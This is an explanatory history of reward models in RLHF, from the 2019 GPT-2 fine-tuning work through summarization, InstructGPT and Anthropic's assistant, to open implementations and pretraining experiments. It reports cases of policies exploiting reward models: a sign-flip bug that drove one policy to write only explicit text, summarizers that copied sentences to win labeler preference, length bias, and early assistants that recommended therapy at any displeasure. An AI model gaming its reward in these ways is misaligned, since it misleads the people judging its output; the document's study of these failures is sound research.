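Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model for only one pass through the labels, with a learning rate that started at 0.0000177 and fell to zero. The style tasks used batches of eight labels, so 5,000 labels gave 625 updates. Summarization used batches of 32, so 60,000 labels gave 1,875 updates. When labels kept arriving during policy training, the team retrained the reward model 19 times, starting each time from the original GPT-2 with a new randomly initialized head.

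### The loss for a choice among four

For a labeler who picks text b out of four, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}\right]$$

where the expectation averages over the collected choices. The published formula lacks the minus sign. Anyone who minimized it as printed would push the chosen text's score down. With two texts instead of four, this is the Bradley-Terry loss.

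Suppose the reward model scores four summaries at 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. It then predicts that the labeler will pick them with probabilities 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. If the labeler picks the second summary, the loss is −log 0.20, or about 1.6, somewhat worse than the 1.39 it would get by scoring all four equally. Training pushes the second summary's score up with a strength of 0.80. It pushes the other scores down in proportion to their predicted probabilities, so most of that downward push falls on the first summary, which the model wrongly scored highest.

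Each choice identifies the best of four texts but doesn't rank the other three. The "5,000 comparisons" in the style tasks were 5,000 such choices, covering 20,000 texts, so they can't be converted directly into the pairwise comparisons used in 2017.

### A small head on a large backbone

The new layer has 1,280 weights and one constant, and the backbone has about 600,000 parameters for each of those weights. Even the small Atari network was about 50 times the size of this layer.

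| | Atari reward network (2017) | GPT-2 reward model (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 65,000 (215,000 if padded) | 774 million |
| Weights that start at random | all of them | 1,280 |
| Human labels | 5,500 pairs per game | 5,000 or 60,000 choices among four |
| Parameters per label | about 12 (39 if padded) | about 155,000 or 13,000 |

The last row suggests a high risk that the GPT-2 reward model would memorize its labels. It had at least several hundred times as many parameters per label as the Atari network, which had itself needed safeguards against memorization. Ziegler's team turned dropout off and relied mainly on showing the network each label only once. This could work because the network had already learned language in pretraining, so the labels only had to teach it which properties of a text the labelers liked.

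### Why the policy had a separate network

The policy and the reward model both started as GPT-2, so a single network with two outputs, one for the next token and one for the score, was a natural design to try. Sharing the network would have saved computation. Ziegler's team also hoped that RL training would improve the shared features and so keep the reward model strong enough that the policy could not exploit it.

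The team tried several times to train one shared network to both write text and score it, but could not get it to work. They had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but 2 million episodes for the policy, each a prompt with one generated text, or at least 33 episodes per label. A shared network would therefore get far more updates for writing than for scoring. To keep it good at scoring, the team would have had to train on the same labels many times, and the network would have overfitted them. They trained two separate copies instead, one for each task.

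Ibarz and colleagues had similar trouble when they shared weights between an Atari policy and its reward model. The GPT-2 result concerns only one ratio of labels to episodes, though, and the authors hoped later work would overcome the difficulty.

### Cheerful and descriptive fiction

For the style tasks, GPT-2 was first trained further on a collection of books. The policy then received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. Freelancers hired through the labeling company Scale AI picked the "most positive and happy" continuation in one task and the "most vividly descriptive" in the other.

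Labelers preferred the model tuned on 5,000 choices to the untuned one for 88% of excerpts on sentiment and 86% on descriptiveness. Each test covered 1,024 excerpts, and a majority of three labelers decided each one. Training on 20,000 choices made almost no difference, since the model trained on 5,000 still won 48% of the time against the one trained on 20,000 on sentiment and 47% on descriptiveness.

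The team also trained a policy to maximize the score from a classifier that distinguished positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices to this one 77% of the time. A small number of labels on the actual task worked better than an automatic score for a related task, evidently because praising a product differs from writing a cheerful scene in a novel.

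Some of the improvement was formulaic. In one published sample, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. The untuned model's three continuations are ordinary lines of dialogue, while the officer smiles in all three of the tuned model's continuations.

Ziegler's team suggested that 5,000 choices were enough because the model had already learned most of what it needed during pretraining. They cited *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, in which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte of Amazon reviews, with no sentiment labels. One of the network's 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A simple threshold on that unit sorted movie reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%. On another set of movie sentences, a simple classifier built on the network's features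 needed only about a dozen labels to match earlier systems.

This makes the explanation plausible for sentiment. It is weaker for descriptiveness because nobody had found a comparable unit for vivid detail, and the earlier network was trained only on reviews, which are full of opinions. The style experiments also did not include a reward model trained from scratch, so they cannot show how many labels pretraining saved.

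The win rates also have limits. The labelers who judged the finished models came from the same pool as the labelers whose judgments had trained them, and the team gave no error bars because it had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. The basic training result is solid, because Hugging Face reproduced the learning curves on both style tasks almost exactly, even though it had to replace a partly lost dataset.

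### The bug that reversed the reward

During the sentiment work, someone reorganized the code and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, so text that the labelers would have rated worse now received a higher reward. This mistake normally produces gibberish, because nonsense also scores badly. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the combined effect was that the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language while training pushed it toward the worst text that was still fluent.

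The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, regardless of their mood. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, even when the opening was innocent. The authors were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had ended. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production, so that a labeler who saw such output could halt the run.

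The accident is only one anecdote, but it suggests what the reward model had learned. If the model had learned only to score happy words highly, the reversed policy would probably have written gloomy fiction. Instead, it had learned the instruction about explicit text well enough for the policy to exploit it. The KL penalty kept the output readable but did not make it acceptable. A model that ranks text from best to worst can guide a policy in either direction, and here the direction depended only on a sign in the code.

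### Summaries that copied

Summarization was harder, and the team collected up to 60,000 choices for each dataset, most of them while the policy was training. The policy read up to 500 tokens of an article or post, followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people online put before a summary. It then wrote up to 75 tokens. Böhm and colleagues, working at the same time, also learned a reward for summaries from human evaluations.

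The table gives the results for the model with 60,000 labels. "TL;DR" is the Reddit dataset, in which the people who wrote the posts also wrote the reference summaries.

| | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the untuned model | 96% | 91% |
| Preferred to a model trained on reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Preferred to the human reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Preferred to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
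| Whole sentences copied from the text | 71% | 98% |
| Accurate summaries, out of 30 | 26 | 29 |

The policy beat human summaries 96% of the time, more often than a model of its size should, and Ziegler and colleagues called the result worrisome. It mostly copied whole sentences instead of summarizing in its own words, although nothing in its architecture was designed for copying. Only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in the human references, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019). Labelers also liked it less than a method that simply takes the first three sentences of the article.

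The copying was somewhat selective. On the news data, the policy's summaries began with the article's first three words 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the rate fell from 28.3% to 0.2% when a post began with a word like "hi" or "okay". Ziegler's team described the policies as "smart copiers". They noted that the untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the policy may have learned from the reward model to copy, but not where to copy from.

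Copying kept the summaries accurate. When the authors checked 30 summaries per dataset, only 6 of the untuned model's were accurate on each. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference summaries raised this to 8 on Reddit and 19 on the news. These models paraphrased, but they swapped names and ran sentences together in ways that changed the meaning. Starting RL from the supervised model cut the share of copied sentences to 6% on Reddit and 30% on the news, but only 11 and 20 of the summaries, respectively, were accurate. Labelers preferred the copying model to this one by 80% to 20% on Reddit and 74% to 26% on the news.

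The exact numbers are uncertain. On Reddit, the model with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons against the model with 30,000, but 79% against the one with 15,000. Hugging Face tried the summarization task and found the training slow and brittle. The reward went up, but the copying did not appear.

### Did the labelers want copying?

Ziegler and colleagues gave two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to mark down summaries that contained information missing from the text, but did not mention copying. When GPT-2 occasionally copied from the beginning of the text, the summary was usually correct, and labelers tended to prefer it. RL then made copying more common. On this explanation, labelers judged the summaries fairly using incomplete instructions.

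That cannot explain why labelers preferred the first three sentences to the human references 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on the news. The authors read the references and found that they were accurate and captured the overall message better. So their other explanation is that labelers took a shortcut, which OpenAI described as "if the summary copies, then select it." Labelers could easily spot a copied sentence, which was nearly always true, and avoid the slow work of checking a paraphrase against the article.

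The agreement figures offer some support for this. Labelers and authors answered some of the same questions, and the table shows how often two people picked the same text out of four.

| | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers, but the detailed figures in its appendix assign those numbers to pairs of labelers.)

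These judgments are hard, since even two authors, who knew exactly what they wanted, disagreed nearly 40% of the time. On sentiment, labelers agreed with the authors at least as often as with each other, but on Reddit summaries they agreed more with each other, which would be expected if they shared a rule that the authors did not. This evidence is suggestive at best, because any figure involving an author has a margin of error of five points.

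A reward model fitted to enough choices averages out random differences between labelers, but if the labelers share a shortcut, more labels only teach the model that shortcut more exactly. The GPT-2 reward model seems to have correctly learned which summaries the labelers picked, and the policy then produced summaries of that kind. Ziegler's team concluded that data quality was the limiting factor. For later work, they proposed collecting labels in batches, which would leave time to check them, and replacing the overall verdict with a more specific task, such as describing what is wrong with a summary or correcting it.

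## How did summarization and InstructGPT settle the design?

Ziegler's team had concluded that label quality was limiting the method, and six of its eight members kept working on the problem. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept the pretrained network and its reward head but changed most of the rest of the method. In 2022 OpenAI applied the result to InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows written instructions. Later papers and code libraries mostly copied the reward model from these two projects.

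### Better labels

The team no longer collected labels while the policy trained. Instead, it sent labelers large batches of summary pairs, retrained its models on all the labels so far, and repeated the cycle. This left time to check the work.

The researchers also worked much more closely with the labelers, who first went through paid training in which they could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers earned an hourly wage, so they had less reason to hurry. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest labelers.

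On pairs of summaries from one supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The 77% comes from the part of the data with the most researcher labels. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. Ziegler's team had found that labelers agreed with each other more often than with researchers on Reddit summaries, but that gap had now closed.

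The labelers' preference for copying also seems to have disappeared on Reddit, where the new labelers rated simple extracts from posts poorly. On news articles, which Stiennon and colleagues used for testing but not training, the labelers still preferred the opening sentences, rating them 6.23 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries. The researchers reviewed 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which the opening sentences scored at least three points higher than the reference. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The references were "highlights" that news sites had written for people who had already read the headline. So at least some of the preference that looked like laziness in 2019 was a reasonable response to bad references.

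The team usually collected one label per pair. A majority vote of three labelers would have raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the same number of labels would have covered only a third as many pairs. The reward model got worse when the team removed low-confidence labels, and it did not improve when they left out the workers who agreed least with the researchers.

### The reward model of 2020

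The team fine-tuned a GPT-3-style language model, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. Both the policy and the reward model started from this supervised summarizer. For the reward model, the team added a linear head with random weights, one for each number in the backbone's vector, or 4,096 weights for the larger model.

The labeler now chose between two summaries instead of four, so the loss returned to the plain Bradley-Terry form. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. As in 2019, the reward model trained on each comparison once. The head was a tiny part of the network, but its random starting weights and the order of the data affected the result, so the researchers trained between 3 and 10 versions with different random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons.

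After training, the summarization researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the human reference summaries averaged zero. Ziegler's team had also rescaled its scores to a variance of 1. The summarization researchers did not, so the gap between two scores was still the model's predicted log odds that a person would prefer the higher-scored summary. For example, they had filtered out reference summaries that were too short or too long, and the reward model later scored these more than 0.5 lower on average. A gap of 0.5 means odds of e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1, in favor of the higher-scored summary.

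The policy then trained on the score minus a KL penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the policy, π^SFT is the frozen supervised summarizer, and β was 0.05. The logarithm is large when the policy writes something that the summarizer would have been unlikely to write. It averaged 14 for the final 6.7B policy, which therefore paid a penalty of about 0.7 per summary. The penalty keeps the policy's output varied. It also keeps that output close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained.

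The RL algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Besides the reward, PPO also uses a value, which estimates at each token how much reward the finished text will earn. Ziegler's team had computed the value with the policy's own network. Stiennon and colleagues used a separate network, initialized from the reward model's weights. In their test, the separate network led to clearly higher reward because updates to the value could no longer damage what the policy had learned in pretraining.

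### Did the summaries get better?

Labelers preferred the 1.3B policy's summaries to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7B policy did even better. Labelers gave 45% of its summaries the top score of 7 for overall quality, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references.

The copying had also disappeared. To measure it, the team counted word pairs that appeared in the same order in the summary and the post. These made up 46% of the 6.7B policy's summaries and 49% of the supervised model's.

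Part of the gain came from the policies writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Length explained about a third of the 6.7B policy's lead over the supervised model, but at equal length labelers would still have preferred its summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

The comparison with supervised learning has a larger weakness. The supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written for free, while the feedback models also learned from judgments that took paid labelers thousands of hours. A fair test would have had labelers spend the same time writing excellent summaries for the supervised models to imitate. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this and said they could not afford it. Their result shows that training on comparisons can make a model's output better than the examples it first imitated, but not whether comparisons are the best use of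 a labeling budget.

### What had the reward model learned?

The 2017 reward networks could fit their labels and still miss what mattered, so Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on specially made texts. In one test, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labelers compared the versions without knowing which had been edited. In another, the researchers reversed who did what to whom in a summary. The table gives results for the 6.7B reward model.

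| Test | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Scores or judges the improved summary higher | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| The same, when the edit made the summary shorter | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| Scores the original above the version with roles reversed | 97.2% | not tested |
| Agrees with a labeler about summaries of news articles | 66.5% | 66.9% |

(The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the edits, including 66.0% instead of 62.6% for the reward model on shortening edits.)

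The role-reversal result is the most informative because the two versions contain nearly the same words, so a network that only rewarded good vocabulary would do little better than chance. The news result is also good because the reward model had been trained only on Reddit posts, about two thirds of them about relationships, yet it predicted a labeler's choice between news summaries about as well as another labeler did.

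The reward model's clear fault was a bias toward length. When an improvement made a summary longer, the reward model and the human judges preferred the improved version equally often, about 89% of the time. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it 14 percentage points less often than the judges did. The labelers had tended to favor longer summaries within the length limit, and the reward model seems to have exaggerated that preference.

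Some smaller tests found stranger errors. A post's title written twice should be a worse summary than the title written once, but the 6.7B model scored the single title higher only 58% of the time. The researchers also added a pointless "What should I do?" to the reference summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories. The 1.3B model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time, probably because so many posts in its training data asked for advice. The larger model did so only about a quarter of the time.

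A single small edit could change the score. Changing "loved" to "liked" in one summary, to match the post, raised its score by 0.82. In another summary, about a poster whose friend had smashed his phone, a labeler changed the loss of a good friend to the loss of a good phone. The labeler meant the edit as an improvement, but the score dropped by 0.64.

The reward model also predicted labelers' preferences better than ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, which scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models but only about 50% of the time on summaries from the feedback policy, which is no better than chance. The 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers 62% of the time on the feedback policy's summaries. Two labelers agreed with each other on only about 60% of these pairs, since both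 summaries were usually good.

### From summaries to instructions

Summarization is one task with a fairly clear standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to requests that OpenAI's customers typed into a test page for its models. Nearly half of the requests asked for new text such as a story or an advertisement, about 12% were open questions, and only 4% asked for a summary.

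About 40 contractors wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts, and ranked the models' responses to another 33,000 prompts for the reward model. PPO then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

Ouyang and colleagues described the reward model as a GPT-3 with its last layer replaced. In an ordinary language model, that layer (the unembedding layer) turns the backbone's vector into a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. They replaced it with a projection that turns the same vector into one number, which is equivalent to adding a reward head to the backbone.

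In InstructGPT's main text, the reward model starts from the supervised fine-tuned model, as it had in 2020. According to the appendix, however, the final reward model started from a 6B GPT-3 that the team had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, including reading comprehension and school science questions. The team used this model for "mostly" historical reasons and got similar results when it started from plain GPT-3 or from the supervised model. Many later recipes start from the supervised model, but InstructGPT is weak evidence for doing so, because its results suggest that the choice matters little, provided the network is pretrained.

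### Ranking four to nine responses

A labeler who has read a prompt and several responses can rank all of them with little extra effort. Ouyang and colleagues therefore showed between 4 and 9 responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. For one prompt, the loss is the average over its pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

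Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the Bradley-Terry rule, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability.

Suppose the reward model scores responses A, B, C and D at 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the labeler ranks them in that order.

| Pairs | Score gap | Predicted probability | Loss for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over D | 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| A over C, B over D | 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
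| A over D | 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 |

The six losses add up to 1.24, so the mean is about 0.21. If the labeler had put D above C, the loss for that pair would have been 1.313 instead of 0.313, and the mean would have risen to 0.37. A model that gave all four responses the same score would have a loss of 0.69.

Ouyang and colleagues tried splitting every ranking into pairs and shuffling them all together, but the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. In a ranking of K responses, each response belongs to K − 1 pairs. With nine responses, the network would therefore be trained on the same response in up to eight separate updates, scattered through training. That is much like going through the data eight times, and these models overfit quickly when trained on the same data more than once.

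The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses also carry less information than 36 independent comparisons could. If A beats B and B beats C, the result for A and C adds nothing new. Nine responses can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most about 18 bits of information, while 36 independent yes-or-no answers could carry 36 bits.

The solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single item in a batch, so that they contribute to the same update. In the example, the comparison with A pushes B's score down and the comparison with C pushes it up by the same amount. These cancel, leaving only a small upward push from the comparison with D. With shuffled pairs, the network would have lowered B's score at one point in training and raised it at another, and it could have memorized the text each time.

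Keeping the pairs together also saves computation. The program runs each of the nine responses through the network once and reuses the scores, whereas treating the 36 pairs separately would mean scoring 72 texts. Lambert points out that dividing by the number of pairs also keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the loss. Without that division, a ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

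### A 6B judge for a 175B writer

Stiennon and colleagues had used a reward model as large as the policy. InstructGPT used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of three sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters.

A 175B reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable. This was also a problem for the value network, which started from the reward model's weights. Using 175B models throughout would also have required much more compute. PPO needs four networks: the policy, the frozen supervised model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value network. At 175B each, they would have had 700 billion parameters in total. With a 6B reward model and value network, the total was about 362 billion. In preliminary experiments, the 6B reward models trained stably over a wide range of settings and led to equally good policies.

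A reward model can usefully score text from a policy about 30 times its size, at least for the kind of request and the amount of training in this project. The team did not publish the preliminary comparison in detail, and it does not show that a small reward model would stay reliable if the policy were trained against it much more heavily.

### How well did it predict people, and did they like the result?

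The team split its labelers into five groups to test whether the reward model had learned the tastes of particular labelers. It trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out labelers with 69.6%. Training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

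A drop of less than three points is small, but all five groups came from the same 40 or so people, whom OpenAI had selected partly because their rankings agreed with its researchers'. The test shows that the reward model generalizes across people hired to the same standard. A second group of labelers, who had not taken the screening test and had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers. They came from the same hiring companies, though, so their preferences are also weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer.

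Labelers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behavior. They also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters, and this result drew the most attention. On tasks where the answer should use only the text in the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

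The reward model and PPO added a lot to what InstructGPT had learned by imitating the labelers' example responses. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against the 175B model fine-tuned only on those examples. This result measures the reward model's contribution better than the comparison with GPT-3, which also includes the gains from imitation.

RL made the models worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. The team largely fixed this by mixing ordinary next-token training into the PPO updates. The instructions also had contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the reward model was trained on different priorities from those used to evaluate the policy.

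Besides training policies with the reward model, the team used it to select the supervised models, because reward scores predicted human preferences better than the usual validation loss did. Two authors also competed to write the best prompt for GPT-3, with an hour each and the winner decided by reward score. These choices would, if anything, have favored the baselines in the later comparisons.

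### Anthropic adopts the design

The design soon reached Anthropic, partly because Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on the reward models of 2017 and 2019, had moved there. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a chat assistant using a reward model, which they called a preference model.

The reward model's construction comes from an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The head and the loss are the same as OpenAI's, although the paper writes the loss in the equivalent form log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)). The 2021 paper added a special token to mark the end of each text, so that the head always computes its score at that token. It also added a stage of training before the reward model was trained on purpose-made labels, using millions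 of comparisons from websites such as Stack Exchange, where readers vote on answers. The researchers tested all this on the summary comparisons that OpenAI had released.

The three projects made different choices around the same core.

| | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model starts from | supervised summarizer | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets | language model trained further on web comparisons |
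| Largest reward model used to train a policy | 6.7B | 6B | 52B |
| Largest policy | 6.7B | 175B | 52B |
| Labeler's task | choose between 2 | rank 4 to 9 | choose between 2 at each turn of a chat |
| Human labels | 64,832 pairs | rankings for 33,207 prompts | about 162,000 pairs |
| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

In contrast to OpenAI, Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and checked the quality of the workers' writing instead of their choices. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. That makes sense if many of the disagreements were random and averaged out in training.

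The scores also gave accurate probabilities under the Bradley-Terry rule. On helpfulness, when the reward model gave one response a 73% chance of winning, people chose it about 73% of the time. On helpfulness and harmlessness together, the model was slightly underconfident. Elo chess ratings follow nearly the same rule as Bradley-Terry, so Bai and colleagues could convert a score gap of 1 into about 174 Elo points.

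Using a single score for both helpfulness and harmlessness caused more trouble. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A refusal, for example, is usually harmless but seldom helpful. Training on both kinds of comparison mostly solved this, particularly for large models. Even so, some early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how the harmlessness data was labeled. Workers had tried to elicit harmful responses and had picked the more harmful one, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request.

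Fluent writing could also mislead the reward model. In one test, a person asks how US presidential elections work. The model strongly favored a fluent explanation with several errors over an answer that admitted to not knowing. Researchers had written the fluent answer by hand, so it was unlike anything in the training data. But people make the same mistake, and Bai and colleagues had not expected their workers to check many facts.

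Their paper also shows how a default comes about. They used the raw score as the reward for simplicity, following Stiennon and colleagues, but wrote that there was "no good reason" to do so. A reward that punished very bad responses more heavily might have been better.

### The design as open code

Lambert prints a complete reward model in about 40 lines of Python, plus one line for the loss, and the steps are the same as in 2020. Because texts in a batch differ in length, the program pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens. It then has to find the last real token in each text before it can pass the vector at that position to the head.

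According to Lambert, most open implementations use a ready-made class, like the one in Hugging Face's Transformers library, that adds a small linear layer to a language model to classify text. To build a reward model, a developer can set the number of classes to one. Most of the remaining work is preparing the data.

The sign is still easy to get wrong. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), a survey of problems with RLHF, prints the loss with the chosen and rejected scores swapped, which has the same effect as the 2019 paper's missing minus sign.

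The released data spread along with the code. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM into reward models, using OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's chat comparisons. It trained with the pairwise loss for a single pass through the data, with one head for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open training recipe, still took its RLHF prompts from Anthropic's dataset, but it did not use the human choices and instead scored new responses with someone else's reward model.

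Several choices from this period became standard. The reward model is a pretrained language model with a linear head on the last token. It is trained on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry loss, usually for one pass. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, teaches this architecture and loss, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) calls them the standard recipe while proposing a change to it. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) also starts from a pretrained model and adds only a randomly initialized linear layer.

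Developers still vary the size of the reward model, the number of responses a labeler sees and the strength of the KL penalty. No improved loss has replaced the plain one. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, added a term to the loss that required a wider score gap between responses when labelers had expressed a stronger preference. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team removed the term because its improvements diminished after scaling.

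## How much did pretraining improve the reward model?

OpenAI and Anthropic built their text reward models on pretrained networks, and neither seems to have published a version trained from scratch on the same labels. We therefore have to infer how much pretraining helped from experiments designed for other purposes. An early experiment on Atari gave discouraging results.

### Photographs did little for Atari

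Ibarz and colleagues tried pretraining part of the reward model and reported the attempt in an appendix of unsuccessful ideas. They hoped the reward model would need fewer labels if it included parts of a network trained on CIFAR, a dataset of small color photographs of subjects such as frogs and trucks. They also tried a convolutional network with random weights. They saw slight gains on a few games but gave no numbers and did not say which of the two networks produced them, so the gains may not have come from pretraining.

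They did not explain the result, but photographs seem like poor preparation for Atari. A CIFAR picture is 32 pixels wide, and one object usually fills it. The Atari reward model received four gray frames, each 84 pixels wide, in which a ball might be a few pixels across. A network trained to name objects learns to give the same answer wherever the object is in the picture, but in Pong nearly everything depends on where the ball is. Photographs also don't move, so training on them doesn't teach a network to compare one frame with the next.

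A language model has none of these problems when it becomes a reward model. It receives the same kind of tokens as in pretraining, and only its last layer is new. Predicting the next word of a story also requires some of the knowledge needed to judge summaries, such as who did what to whom.

The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because two other failed attempts used Atari frames. Copying weights from the policy to the reward model, or sharing them between the two, made training unstable. The policy was also a limited source of knowledge, since it had started by imitating only three to nine recorded episodes of each game. Ibarz and colleagues also tried a technique for learning from unlabeled frames, which the agent produced by the million. It brought little improvement and more instability, and they could not tell whether the cause was the appearance of Atari games or reward learning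 itself.

The same idea worked better in later work on a 3D game world. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained agents to follow spoken-style requests in a virtual playhouse, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. The reward model had the same architecture as the agent and started from the weights of an agent that had learned by imitating people. The team found that the reward model improved when they kept training it to imitate people while fitting it to human judgments. So a policy's weights can be a workable starting point for a reward model. The experiment provides little evidence about whether this reduces the number of labels needed, however, because raters supplied 5.1 million marks of progress or regress.

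### The closest thing to a controlled test

A clean experiment would train two networks of the same size and design on the same labels, one from random weights and one from pretrained weights. *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) came fairly close, again in a game. The game was Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for the Xbox in which players first run from a starting point to one of three launch pads. A transformer with 103 million parameters learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play and then 300 recordings of this run. The researchers wanted it to choose one particular pad every time.

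Jelley and colleagues trained one reward model on the pretrained transformer's output vectors and another on random linear projections of the screen. The model that used the transformer's vectors predicted unseen comparisons more accurately at every number of labels they tried, and it passed 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons. A program made the labels by comparing recordings of the agent's runs. It ranked reaching the right pad above reaching a wrong one, and a wrong one above none, and it broke ties in favor of the faster run. Because the researchers paired every recording with every other, 100 comparisons require only about 15 recordings.

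That saving is striking, but pretraining was not the only difference between the two models. The transformer combined about three seconds of play, while the random projection turned each moment into a separate vector. A transformer with random weights would have been a fairer comparison. The pretrained transformer had also just been trained on this same run. The labels followed a simple rule that a program could apply.

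### BERT against word vectors

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) provides the most informative early comparison for text. It used human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Five crowdworkers rated each summary from −1 to 1. In each round of testing, the reward model learned from 1,600 of the summaries (64%).

The researchers compared three encoders, which turn text into vectors. Two of them, CNN-RNN and PMeans-RNN, started from GloVe vectors, which represent single words and are computed from how often words appear near each other in a large body of text. CNN-RNN learned from the ratings how to combine words into sentences and sentences into a document. PMeans-RNN combined the words with a fixed kind of average and learned only how to combine the sentences. The third encoder was BERT-Large, a transformer that Google had pretrained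 on books and Wikipedia, mainly by having it fill in hidden words. The researchers kept BERT's weights frozen because the dataset was small and fine-tuning would have taken a lot of compute.

They also tried two ways of turning the vectors into a score. One was a small neural network that could combine the article and summary vectors freely. The other was a fixed formula that raised the score when summary sentences resembled the article and lowered it when they resembled each other. For the fixed formula, the encoders only had to represent single sentences, so they had no RNN. They trained all these models on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows how well ranking summaries by score matched the human ranking (Spearman correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

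| Encoder | Pretrained part | Small network | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-RNN | word vectors | 0.318 | 0.396 |
| PMeans-RNN | word vectors | 0.354 | 0.370 |
| BERT-Large | entire encoder | 0.505 | 0.325 |

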